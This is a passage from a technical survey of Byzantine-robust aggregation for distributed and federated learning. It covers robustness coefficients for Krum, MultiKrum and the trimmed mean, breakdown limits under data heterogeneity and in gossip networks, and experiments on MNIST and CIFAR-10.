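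For Krum, they reduced the upper bound from $6\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ to $(\sqrt2+1)^2\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$, which replaces the factor 6 with 5.83. For an even number of workers, their lower bound is

$$\kappa^*\ge\frac{n-2}{n-2f+2}.$$

The example behind it resembles the one with −1 and 1. Of ten updates, four are 1 and six are 0, and two workers are corrupted. Krum returns 0. If both attackers sent 0, the honest updates are split evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Krum's squared error is then also 0.25, equal to the variance, so $\kappa^*$ is at least 1. Krum always returns a single update, which can be a poor summary of the honest group however few attackers there are.

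They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust when it selects all its updates from one set of scores, the version that the 2017 paper had left open. With $m=n-f$, the upper bound is

$$\kappa^*\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2,$$

or the bound for Krum if that is smaller. For $n>3f$, the lower bound is $4f/(n-2f)$, four times the limit that applies to every rule. With 100 workers and $f=10$, $\kappa^*$ lies between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum and between 0.50 and 2.62 for MultiKrum. The two ranges overlap, so these bounds alone do not prove that MultiKrum is better, although in practice it usually is.

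Averaging only a few updates does not improve the guarantee. With 100 workers and $f=10$, the upper bound stays at 6.56 until $m$, the number of updates averaged, reaches 39, and then starts to fall. When the corrupted share is very small, the bound starts to fall when $m$ is about 17 percent of the number of workers.

Bareilles and colleagues present their results as a correction because Allouah and colleagues had called their 2023 analysis tight. The correction is smaller than this suggests, since Allouah and colleagues claimed tightness only in order of magnitude. Their example with −1 and 1 already gave a lower bound of 1 for Krum with 100 workers and $f=10$, and the new bound is 1.20. The proof for MultiKrum is the larger advance. The exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians are still unknown.

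The next table compares the best upper bounds from the two papers, with $m=n-f$ for MultiKrum.

| Corrupted share | Limit for every rule | Trimmed mean | Both medians | Krum | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 36 | 36 | 17.5 | 17.3 |
| 49% | 24.5 | 3,749 | 2,601 | 149 | 149 |

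The trimmed mean has the best guarantee of these rules when up to 20 percent of workers are corrupted, and the worst at 49 percent. The table ranks only guarantees, since a rule with a high entry may be better than its proof shows. Gaucher and colleagues come closer to the limit with a rule related to Huber's estimator, which limits the influence of distant updates. Its coefficient is $2f/(n-3f)$, or 0.29 at 10 percent, but the guarantee holds only when fewer than a third of the workers are corrupted.

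### Guessing the number of corrupted workers

The trimmed mean, Krum and MultiKrum need a value for $f$, which the server does not know, so it has to use a guess, $\hat f$. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the harm a wrong guess does.

If the guess about how many workers are corrupted is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a trimmed mean that drops five values at each end has no bound on its error when 10 of 100 workers are corrupted.

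If the guess is too high, the rule still works, but its coefficient cannot be below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

The proof uses the zeros and ones again. Let $n-\hat f$ workers send 0 and $\hat f$ send 1. A rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ corrupted workers must return 0, because every 1 might come from a corrupted worker. But if only $f$ workers are corrupted and they all sent 0, every 1 came from an honest worker. The honest workers' values then have mean $\hat f/(n-f)$, and dividing the square of this mean by their variance gives the bound.

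With 100 workers and ten attackers, correctly guessing 10 attackers gives a bound of $10/80=0.125$, while guessing 40 gives $40/50=0.8$. The higher guess makes the unavoidable squared error 6.4 times as large and raises the unavoidable distance from 0.35 to 0.89 times the honest workers' standard deviation. Even if no worker is corrupted, a guess of 40 gives $40/60=0.67$. Chen and colleagues also found a rule whose coefficient is at most 84 times the bound, so the formula correctly describes how the smallest achievable error grows, but only to within that factor.

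Rules that need no guess have the same problem. Both medians tolerate 49 corrupted workers out of 100, so the theorem applies to them as if the server had guessed 49. With ten attackers, their coefficient is at least $49/41=1.20$, almost ten times the limit for a correct guess.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean by training an image classifier with 16 workers on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes. The corrupted workers sent random vectors, a much cruder attack than the theorems allow. The table gives the percentage of pictures the model classified correctly.

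| Guess $\hat f$ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

A model that guessed at random would be right 10 percent of the time. With four attackers, guessing that there are three ruins the model. When the workers hold similar data, guessing seven instead of four lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the server should guess high. When their data are very different, the same guess lowers accuracy by almost eleven points, and with no attackers it lowers accuracy by 22 points compared with plain averaging.

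## Why does the limit fall when workers hold different data or have no server?

The median of the workers' updates stays bounded as long as fewer than half of them are corrupted, but training also requires the model to improve over many rounds. When honest workers hold very different data, attackers can prevent that improvement with far fewer than half of the workers. The one-half limit also assumes that each worker sends a single message to a server. If workers exchange messages directly, a corrupted worker can send different messages to different workers, which lowers the limit to one third.

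### Measuring the differences between honest workers

A worker's loss measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits that worker's data. An honest worker normally sends the gradient of its loss, the vector pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the server moves the model in the opposite direction. The goal is to minimise $L_H$, the average loss of the honest workers. If those workers hold different data, their gradients differ even when computed exactly, so an attacker can send a false gradient that resembles an honest one.

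Many analyses assume that the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds some fixed value $G^2$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (*Robust Distributed Learning*, 2023) used two data points to show that this assumption fails even for least squares. One honest worker has the loss $\theta^2/2$, and the other's loss does not depend on $\theta$. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, so the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed value once $\theta$ is large enough.

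They therefore used a weaker condition from research on distributed training without attackers, called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. It lets the variance of the honest gradients grow with the squared length of their average. For every $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $H$ is the set of honest workers and $L_i$ is the loss of worker $i$. In the example with two data points, the average gradient is $\theta/2$. Its square equals the variance, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=1$.

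At the best model for the honest workers, the average gradient is zero, so $G^2$ must be at least the variance of their gradients there. $G$ reflects differences in which model is best for each worker, while $B$ reflects that changing the model affects some workers' losses much more than others'. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues proved that $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$ is always large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of any honest worker's loss and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. This value can be larger than necessary. If all the losses have the same constant curvature, it gives $B^2=1$, although $B^2=0$ is enough.

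### The limit of 1/(2 + B²)

The main theorem of Allouah and colleagues states that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error under this condition unless

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

| $B^2$ | Limit on the corrupted share | Of 10 workers | Of 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 49 |
| 1 | 33% | 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 17% | 1 | 16 |
| 9 | 9% | 0 | 9 |

The last two columns give the largest whole number of corrupted workers below the limit.

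The proof constructs two situations that the server cannot tell apart. A simplified version needs only ten workers and one parameter:

- Workers 1 and 2 behave as if their loss were $\tfrac12(\theta-1000)^2$.
- Workers 3 to 8 have flat losses, because their data contain no information about $\theta$. They always send 0.
- Workers 9 and 10 behave as if their loss were $\tfrac12\theta^2$.

The best model for the honest workers is $\theta=1000$ if workers 9 and 10 are corrupted, and $\theta=0$ if workers 1 and 2 are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any model it chooses is wrong by at least 500 in one of them. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make this error arbitrarily large.

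The remaining check is how much the honest workers differ. With workers 9 and 10 corrupted, two of the eight honest gradients equal $g=\theta-1000$ and six are zero. Their average is $g/4$, its square is $g^2/16$, and the variance is $3g^2/16$. The condition therefore holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=3$, and it also holds with these values when workers 1 and 2 are corrupted. For $B^2=3$, the theorem's limit is one fifth, which is exactly two workers out of ten. With $n$ workers, the ratio of the variance to the squared average is $(n-2f)/f$, and setting $B^2$ equal to this ratio gives the general limit. The published proof uses slightly curved losses for the middle group instead of flat ones, and moves the two minima further apart as that curvature shrinks.

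The example also gives the formula a simple meaning. Only four of the ten workers appear to know anything about $\theta$, and two of those four are corrupted, so the ordinary one-half ceiling applies to them. If a share $s$ of the honest workers has information about a parameter and the others have none, then $B^2=1/s-1$. The attackers must be fewer than the informed honest workers:

$$f<\frac{n-f}{1+B^2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac fn<\frac1{2+B^2}.$$

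Suppose several hospitals train a model together, and only one honest hospital in five has patients with a certain rare disease. For a parameter that only those patients affect, $B^2$ is 4 and the limit is 17 percent. The other honest hospitals have no data on the disease, so they cannot help the server tell honest updates from false ones.

The theorem describes the worst case for a given $B$. For some set of losses with that $B$, every algorithm fails, but other sets may be easier. Two groups of workers can have the same $B^2$ even if many honest workers in one group each have a little information about a parameter and a few in the other have a lot.

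### When robust gradient descent converges

Robust gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent in which a robust aggregation rule replaces the average. Its convergence depends on the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which limits the rule's squared error to $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. Write $g_t$ for the true average gradient in round $t$, $R_t$ for the server's aggregate and $L$ for the greatest curvature of the average loss. With a step size of $1/L$, each round satisfies

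$$L_H(\theta_{t+1})\le L_H(\theta_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\Big(\|g_t\|^2-\|R_t-g_t\|^2\Big).$$

The loss therefore falls whenever the aggregation error is smaller than the gradient itself. Under gradient dissimilarity, the squared error is at most $\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|g_t\|^2$. Part of it grows in proportion to the squared gradient, and if $\kappa B^2$ is 1 or more, this part alone can cancel all progress. If $\kappa B^2<1$, adding up the inequality over $T$ rounds gives

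$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|^2\le\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2L\,\Delta_0}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. More rounds shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. For a rule that reached this value, the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ would become $f/n<1/(2+B^2)$, the same limit as in the impossibility theorem. The remaining squared gradient would be at most

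$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than a quarter of this. When 10 percent of workers are corrupted, the factor in front of $G^2$ is 0.125 at $B^2=0$, 0.25 at $B^2=4$ and 1 at $B^2=7$, and it becomes infinite at $B^2=8$.

Different data may also slow training down. The bound on the number of rounds is twice as large when $\kappa B^2$ is one half as when it is close to zero. In 2023 it was an open question whether every robust algorithm has to slow down in this way. The theorem also assumes that honest workers compute exact gradients of their losses. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) uses the same dissimilarity condition but studies the more common case, in which honest workers estimate gradients from random batches of data.

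#### The gap that known rules leave

Known rules have coefficients above $f/(n-2f)$, so their guarantees stop holding at a smaller share of attackers than the theorem's limit. One of the closest is a rule from Gaucher and colleagues that is related to Huber's estimator and has a coefficient of $2f/(n-3f)$. Substituting this into $\kappa B^2<1$ gives a limit of $1/(3+2B^2)$.

Adding nearest neighbour mixing before another rule gives a coefficient of the right order of magnitude but with a large constant. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, give a bound for mixing followed by the trimmed mean, either median or MultiKrum:

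$$\kappa\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\left(1+\Big(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\Big)^2\right).$$

The next table shows how many corrupted workers out of 100 each guarantee covers. The column for the trimmed mean uses its best known coefficient without mixing.

| $B^2$ | Limit for every algorithm | Rule related to Huber's estimator | Trimmed mean | Mixing, then another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 33 | 49 | 49 |
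| 1 | 33 | 19 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Mixing has the weakest guarantee here, although it is one of the strongest methods in experiments. The coefficients are finite for any corrupted share below one half (one third for the rule related to Huber's estimator), so a small enough $B$ always satisfies the condition in that range. The theory therefore predicts well how tolerance changes with heterogeneity, but the proven numbers are too low to estimate what a real system can tolerate.

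In a least-squares test, Allouah and colleagues gave each of seven honest workers a single data point and added three corrupted workers. With nearest neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean, training converged under all four attacks tested. They also compared the measured loss with their bound for 20 honest and up to 19 corrupted workers. The two had similarly shaped curves, but once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupted, the bound was uninformative because it exceeded the untrained model's loss.

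### The test with one digit per worker

Allouah and colleagues also looked for the point at which training fails in practice. They used a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and gave each of ten honest workers images of only one digit. They then added one to nine corrupted workers, which reversed the direction of their updates. The model was logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and each run lasted 500 rounds. The server applied nearest neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

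All four combinations failed once the corrupted share passed one quarter, which happened with the fourth corrupted worker (three make up 23 percent of the total and four make up 29 percent). According to the appendix, they failed even before one quarter, which would mean with the third. Either way, training failed far below the 50 percent that these rules tolerate in a single round. It failed because only one honest worker in this setting has images of any given digit, so a rule that discounts unusual updates can easily discount that worker.

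The result fits the theorem but does not confirm its formula, because a limit of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$ and the experiment did not establish that value independently. Allouah and colleagues did estimate $G$ and $B$ for the same task, by comparing gradients at 101 points on a line between a good model and a very bad one. But they considered only values of $B^2$ up to $(n-2f)/f$ and chose the one that gave the smallest error bound. Under the formula, these are exactly the values at which the system can tolerate the actual number of attackers, so the estimate could not have predicted failure at any share.

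The four combinations all begin with the same mixing step, so they are not four independent tests. The attack was also simple. A cleverer attack might succeed with fewer attacking workers, and a better rule might tolerate more of them.

### What has improved since

This limit applies to every algorithm, so the only ways to improve are to find rules that perform better when the share of attackers is below the limit, or to add assumptions that exclude the worst cases.

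#### Clipping updates

Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length, without changing its direction, and it can do harm when that maximum is fixed. In the 2024 paper, Allouah and colleagues tested fixed clipping with three attackers and ten honest workers that each held one class of MNIST images. It worked well when the attackers reversed their updates but failed completely when they trained on false labels. A fixed maximum also breaks the guarantee that $\kappa$ expresses. If every honest worker sends the same vector, the honest variance is zero, so the guarantee requires the rule to return that vector exactly, but clipping shortens it if it exceeds the maximum.

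Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping, sets the maximum length from the updates themselves. It clips the $\lfloor 2f(n-f)/n\rfloor$ longest updates to the length of the next longest. With 13 workers, three of them corrupted, it shortens the four longest updates to the length of the fifth longest. Clipping adds at most $2f/(n-2f)$ to the coefficient of the aggregation rule applied afterwards, and so at most triples it. In the experiments it improved accuracy, with the largest gains when the workers' data were very different or the corrupted share was close to the breakdown point.

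The worst-case guarantee is thus slightly weaker, but the method can avoid the lower bound when training starts from a reasonable model. In the example with ten workers, the error is unbounded only because the two possible minima can lie arbitrarily far apart. If we replace 1,000 with $z$ and no honest gradient at the starting model $\theta_0$ is longer than $c$, then $|\theta_0|$ and $|\theta_0-z|$ are both at most $c$, so the minima are at most $2c$ apart. Adaptive clipping makes use of this by keeping a corrupted update no longer than an honest one. If the starting model is arbitrary, only the older guarantee holds.

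#### Using more data

In some problems, collecting more data reduces $B$. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied regression in which each honest worker draws $\tau$ new examples every round, in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. They found that in the linear case, the quantity corresponding to $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$. If it is 2 with 100 examples per round, it is about 0.2 with 1,000, and $1/(2+B^2)$ rises from 25 to 45 percent. Enough examples per round therefore make convergence possible for any fixed $\kappa$ and any corrupted share below one half.

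This does not contradict the 2023 theorem, because Toso and colleagues assume that every honest worker's inputs have the same spread in every direction. With unlimited data, all the linear regression losses then have the same curvature, and the workers differ only in where their minimum lies. In the ten-worker example, six workers have no information about the parameter, and more data of the same kind would not give them any. A hospital that has no patients with the rare disease is in the same position, however many other patients it treats.

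Even under this assumption, part of the error remains, proportional to $\kappa$ times the average squared distance between the honest workers' true models. More data remove the sampling noise but not the real differences between workers.

#### Reweighting the classes

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) considers workers that have the same classes in different proportions. Each worker reweights its examples so that every class counts equally. If images of a given class come from the same distribution at every worker, the honest workers' gradients approach the same value as the amount of data grows, so both $G$ and $B$ can approach zero.

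Corrupted workers can still influence the target proportions. They do the most damage by putting all their weight on the class with the least weight among honest workers. The method also needs every worker to have examples of every class with a positive target weight, so it could not help in the test where each worker had examples of only one digit.

### Why the limit is one third without a server

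Suppose three workers, A, B and C, exchange messages directly to agree on the average of the honest workers' values. A and B are honest and hold 0 and 1. C is corrupted and reports its value as 0 to A and as 1 to B.

A cannot rule out that B is the corrupted worker. In that case, A and C would be honest and both hold 0, which would already be the right answer, so A must keep 0. B must likewise keep 1, because A could be the corrupted one. The two workers that are actually honest, A and B, therefore never get any closer to their average of 0.5. Asking B what it heard from C does not help A, since a corrupted B could lie about that too.

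With a server, C can send only one number, and the median of three numbers tolerates one bad value. Without a server, one corrupted worker out of three is too many. Replacing each worker with a group of equal size extends the argument to any number of workers divisible by three. This limit goes back to the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982. Byzantine workers are named after that problem.

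Digital signatures can remove C's advantage. If C signs every message, A and B can compare what they received, and two different signed values for the same round prove that C cheated. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* describes a system in which workers pass on updates and any such proofs, permanently exclude any worker proven to have cheated, and each apply MultiKrum to the same remaining set. Robustness then requires at least $2f+3$ accepted updates, of which at most $f$ are corrupted. Out of 100 accepted updates, up to 48 may be corrupted, whereas the one-third limit allows 33 corrupted workers out of 100.

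The system needs a trusted register of keys, which restricts it to groups with known members. An attacker who steals an honest worker's key can get that worker permanently excluded. Honest workers can detect a contradiction only after one of them has seen both signed messages, and they may compute different models until the proof has spread.

### Sparse networks

In many networks each worker communicates with only a few neighbours. A common method for such networks is gossip, in which every worker repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours:

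$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-x_j).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between workers $i$ and $j$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Without attackers, all the values approach the overall average. A single corrupted neighbour can move this sum to any value, just as a single corrupted worker can move an average at a server.

The overall corrupted share is not enough to describe what a sparse network tolerates, because the result also depends on who is connected to whom. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, replaced it with two quantities. One is $b$, the largest total weight of corrupted neighbours that any honest worker has. If all links have weight 1, $b$ is simply a number of neighbours. The other is the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ of the network that remains when only honest workers and the links between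 them are left:

$$\mu_2=\min_{\sum x_i=0}\ \frac{\sum_{\text{links}}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The minimum is over all ways of giving the honest workers values that add up to zero but are not all zero. The algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ measures how strongly the links connect the most weakly connected parts of the network. If the honest workers form two separate groups, each group can have its own constant value without any link joining different values, so $\mu_2$ is zero. $\mu_2$ is also the second smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, the matrix with the total weight of each worker's links on its diagonal and $-w_{ij}$ elsewhere.

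Gaucher and colleagues proved that a guarantee based on these two quantities is possible only if

$$2b<\mu_2.$$

Their standard for success is modest. Communication must bring the honest workers' values closer, on average, to their original mean.

A complete network, in which every worker has a link to every other, gives the familiar one third. With $h$ honest workers and links of weight 1, values that add up to zero satisfy

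$$\sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)^2=h\sum_i x_i^2,$$

so $\mu_2=h=n-f$. Every honest worker has $f$ corrupted neighbours, and the condition becomes $2f<n-f$, or $f<n/3$.

The next table applies the condition to several networks of honest workers. It also includes the stricter condition $4b<\mu_2$, which a practical method by Gaucher and colleagues requires.

| Network of honest workers | $\mu_2$ | Corrupted neighbours allowed by the limit | With the practical method |
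|---|---|---|---|
| 20 workers, all connected | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Two connected groups of 13, each worker with 8 links to the other group | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Two connected groups of 10, each worker with 1 link to the other group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of 20 workers | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

#### Three groups instead of three workers

The proof extends the argument about A, B and C to three fully connected groups of $m$ workers. Each worker also has links to $k$ workers in each of the other two groups. One group is corrupted, and the two honest groups hold different values. The corrupted workers send each honest neighbour the value that its own group holds. Honest workers cannot rule out that the group with the other value is the corrupted one, so no honest worker changes its value.

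Each honest worker has $k$ corrupted neighbours, so $b=k$. To find $\mu_2$, we assign the value 1 to one honest group and −1 to the other. The $mk$ links between the groups each contribute $2^2=4$, and the squared values add up to $2m$. The ratio is $4mk/2m=2k$, which is also the minimum, so $\mu_2=2b$, exactly where the guarantee ends.

Additional honest neighbours within a worker's own group do not help. With groups of 1,000 and $k=1$, each honest worker has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one corrupted neighbour, yet no algorithm succeeds. All but one of the honest neighbours belong to the worker's own group and provide no information about the other group. The corrupted neighbour can contradict the one honest neighbour that does.

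The theorem shows that when $\mu_2\le2b$, any given algorithm fails on some network with those values of $\mu_2$ and $b$, though not necessarily on all of them. A guarantee that uses only $\mu_2$ and $b$ must therefore require $\mu_2>2b$. A guarantee that uses other properties of the network might allow more corrupted neighbours in particular cases.

#### A method that tolerates one fifth

In the practical method, each worker calculates the differences between its own value and its neighbours' values, clips the longest ones, and then adds up all the differences. When links have weight 1, the maximum length after clipping is the length of the $2b$-th longest difference. A robust average of the neighbours' values would be less suitable because one worker's neighbours may not represent the whole network.

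In a complete network, the condition $4b<\mu_2$ allows fewer than one fifth of the workers to be corrupted. This is below the limit of one third but much better than earlier guarantees. With 100 honest workers, the method tolerates 24 corrupted ones, while a 2023 method by Wu, Chen and Ling is guaranteed to tolerate only one. Gaucher and colleagues also found a clipping rule that reaches the full limit, but it requires knowing which workers are honest. As of 2025, it was not known whether a rule could reach the limit without that information.

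The experiments tested the new clipping method on MNIST with the network of two groups of 13, giving each honest worker one to eleven corrupted neighbours. A new attack pushed the two most weakly connected parts of the network in opposite directions. It damaged three competing methods more than two older attacks did, but the clipping method was highly resilient. Each configuration ran only once, with a single random seed.

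#### Errors accumulate over many exchanges

A server can combine all the updates in one step, whereas gossip usually needs several. Each step brings the honest workers closer together but also lets the corrupted ones move the average. In a complete network with 100 honest and five corrupted workers, a single step of the practical method reduces the mean squared error to at most 20 percent of its initial value. If the workers continue until they agree, the squared shift of their average is at most 125 percent of the initial variance. The honest workers then hold the same value, but this bound allows it to be further from the correct average than a typical honest value was at the start.

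Delays reduce the tolerance further. If workers waited for all their neighbours, a single corrupted worker could stop the training by sending nothing. Workers can instead continue once the missing messages have a total weight of at most $b$. The simplest version of the guarantee then requires $8b<\mu_2$, which in a complete network means fewer than one ninth of the workers may be corrupted.

The one-third limit also depends on using a modest standard for success. A stricter standard requires the honest workers to agree on a point within the convex hull of their starting values, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For vectors with $d$ entries, iterative methods that meet this standard need at least $(d+2)f+1$ workers to tolerate $f$ corrupted ones. For single numbers this is $3f+1$, so the limit is still one third, but for vectors with 1,000 entries, tolerating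 one corrupted worker requires at least 1,003 workers. Training does not need such strict agreement, so Gaucher and colleagues could prove a limit that does not depend on the dimension.

### Rankings without a server

Workers may also want to agree on a ranking instead of a model. In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026), each worker turns its ranking into numbers, averages these with its neighbours' by gossip, and turns the result back into a ranking. One of the paper's methods is the Borda count, which orders the alternatives by their average rank.

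The usual definition of breakdown does not fit a ranking of a few alternatives, because such a ranking cannot move arbitrarily far. Le Caillec and colleagues instead measure the share of votes an adversary must replace to reverse the order of at least $\delta$ pairs in the final ranking, which resembles the threshold breakdown point for numbers. Their lower bound on this share is $r/(2M)$, where $r$ is how far the averaged numbers can move before the ranking changes and $M$ is the greatest length of any one worker's vector of numbers.

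For three alternatives with average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, $r$ is 0.35 and $M$ is 3.74, so the result is safe as long as less than 4.7 percent of the votes are false. Direct counting gives a higher figure, because replacing one of the $N$ votes changes the gap between two average ranks by at most $4/N$, so closing a gap of 0.5 takes at least 12.5 percent of the votes. The closeness of the vote matters more here than any general limit such as one third.

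In another simulation, 3,000 workers ranked seven alternatives, with up to 45 percent submitting the reverse of the true order. The ranking withstood considerably more false votes than the lower bound guarantees. The tolerated share fell slightly between 10,000 and 20,000 exchanges, as the false votes spread through the network.

In this analysis, corrupted workers misreport only their initial ranking and then follow the averaging procedure. They do not send different values to different neighbours, so the argument for the one-third limit does not apply. Le Caillec and colleagues suggest that converting the numbers back into a ranking also protects against workers that inject arbitrary values during the averaging. For the Borda count, however, the conversion only reverses the sign of the averages and sorts them, which does not limit any value. A corrupted worker that keeps reporting the same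 false numbers, whatever its neighbours send, can gradually pull the whole network's averages towards those numbers and so determine the final ranking.

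## Do systems fail where the breakdown point predicts?

If an aggregation rule's breakdown point determines whether training succeeds, accuracy should stay high until the share of corrupted workers passes that point, then collapse. Some experiments show a collapse at the predicted share. In many others, accuracy declines gradually, or an attack succeeds with a tenth of the workers or fewer corrupted.

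Most of these experiments concern federated learning, a form of distributed training in which workers keep their data on their own devices. Each worker trains its own copy of the model for several steps, and the server then combines the copies.

### A defence built on a robust line

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting*, ran the most direct test, because their defence contains a slope estimator that they could exchange for another. They started from a weakness of the median, which ignores unusual but honest values when workers hold different data. Their server instead uses a robust line to judge each value, and then takes a weighted average of the models. For each parameter, it works as follows:

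1. Sort the workers' values and give each value its rank, from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest.
2. Fit a line to value against rank with the repeated median.
3. Find each value's residual $r$, its vertical distance from the line, and the median size $m$ of all the residuals.
4. Give each value a confidence between 0 and 1 that depends on its residual.

Apart from a small correction for extreme ranks, the confidence is

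$$w=\min\left(1,\frac{c}{|r|}\right),\qquad c=1.48\,\lambda\sqrt{\frac2n}\left(1+\frac{5}{n-1}\right)m.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the width of the zone of full confidence. If the confidence is at or below a cut-off $\delta$, the server sets it to zero and replaces the value with the one on the line. The server then adds up each worker's confidence over all parameters, giving more weight to parameters on which the confidences differ widely, and uses these totals as the weights in the average.

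Suppose ten workers each send one of the ten length measurements as their value for one parameter, except that one sends 1,000 instead of 9.6. The repeated median gives the line $9.72+0.067\times\text{rank}$. The honest values lie within 0.05 of this line, and the false one is about 990 away. With $\lambda=2$, six honest values get full confidence and the other three get about two thirds. The six include 9.8 and 10.3, the honest values furthest from the median, because the line follows the spread of the data. The server replaces the 1,000 with 10.38.

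### What 29.3 percent means for ranks

The Theil-Sen estimator can replace the repeated median in the second step. Its usual breakdown point of 29.3 percent assumes that an adversary can choose both coordinates of a bad point. Here an attacker chooses only a value, and sorting determines the rank.

Sorting helps the attacker in one respect, because no slope between two sorted values is negative and bad slopes therefore cannot cancel each other as they can in ordinary regression. If the corrupted workers send widely spaced values such as 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, every slope that involves one of them is large. Only pairs of honest values give ordinary slopes, and the limit is again 29.3 percent.

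If all the corrupted workers send the same huge value, however, the slopes between them are zero. Only pairs of one honest and one corrupted value then have large slopes. In a large sample these pairs make up a share of $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which reaches one half only when half of the workers are corrupted. Splitting the corrupted workers equally between a huge positive and a huge negative value also makes the slopes between the two groups large. The estimator then breaks when

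$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}=\frac12,$$

which gives one third.

Ten workers give 45 pairwise slopes, so 23 large ones are enough to break the estimator. An attacker who controls three workers produces 24 large slopes if they report widely spaced values, but only 21 if they report identical values, and then needs a fourth worker. The repeated median tolerates four corrupted workers out of ten whether their values are spaced or identical.

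### The experiment with three estimators

Fu and colleagues tried the repeated median, Theil-Sen and the plain median in their defence, with 16 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\delta$. The task was to recognise MNIST digits. The attackers used label flipping, training their models on images of a 1 labelled as a 7.

With nine attackers, the repeated median stayed above 89 percent accuracy in all 16 settings. Theil-Sen stayed above 91 percent in 13 settings but fell to 49.28, 75.83 and 79.91 percent in the other three. Fu and colleagues attribute Theil-Sen's weakness to its lower breakdown point.

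The number of participants makes this explanation implausible. The results table omits this number, but the MNIST experiment with label flipping had 100 participants, so the nine attackers were 9 percent. They could corrupt at most 855 of the 4,950 slopes, or 17 percent, but breaking the estimator takes about half. With only ten participants, nine attackers would have been 90 percent, and the other two estimators could not have withstood them either.

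The size of the loss is also hard to reconcile with a successful attack. Only about a tenth of the test images show a 1, so a model that mistook every 1 for a 7 would lose about 11 percentage points. A fall from 94 to 49 percent means training failed more generally.

A more likely cause is the choice of $\lambda$ and $\delta$, which determine how far a value may lie from the line before the server replaces it. For 100 workers, this distance is about $0.22\,\lambda/\delta$ times the median residual. The table shows the five settings with the largest distances and their accuracy, in percent, with nine attackers.

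| $\lambda$ | $\delta$ | Distance allowed, in median residuals | Repeated median | Theil-Sen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 110 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 66 | 94.9 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 44 | 94.9 | 49.3 | 94.4 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 22 | 95.3 | 79.9 | 94.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 22 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 95.2 |

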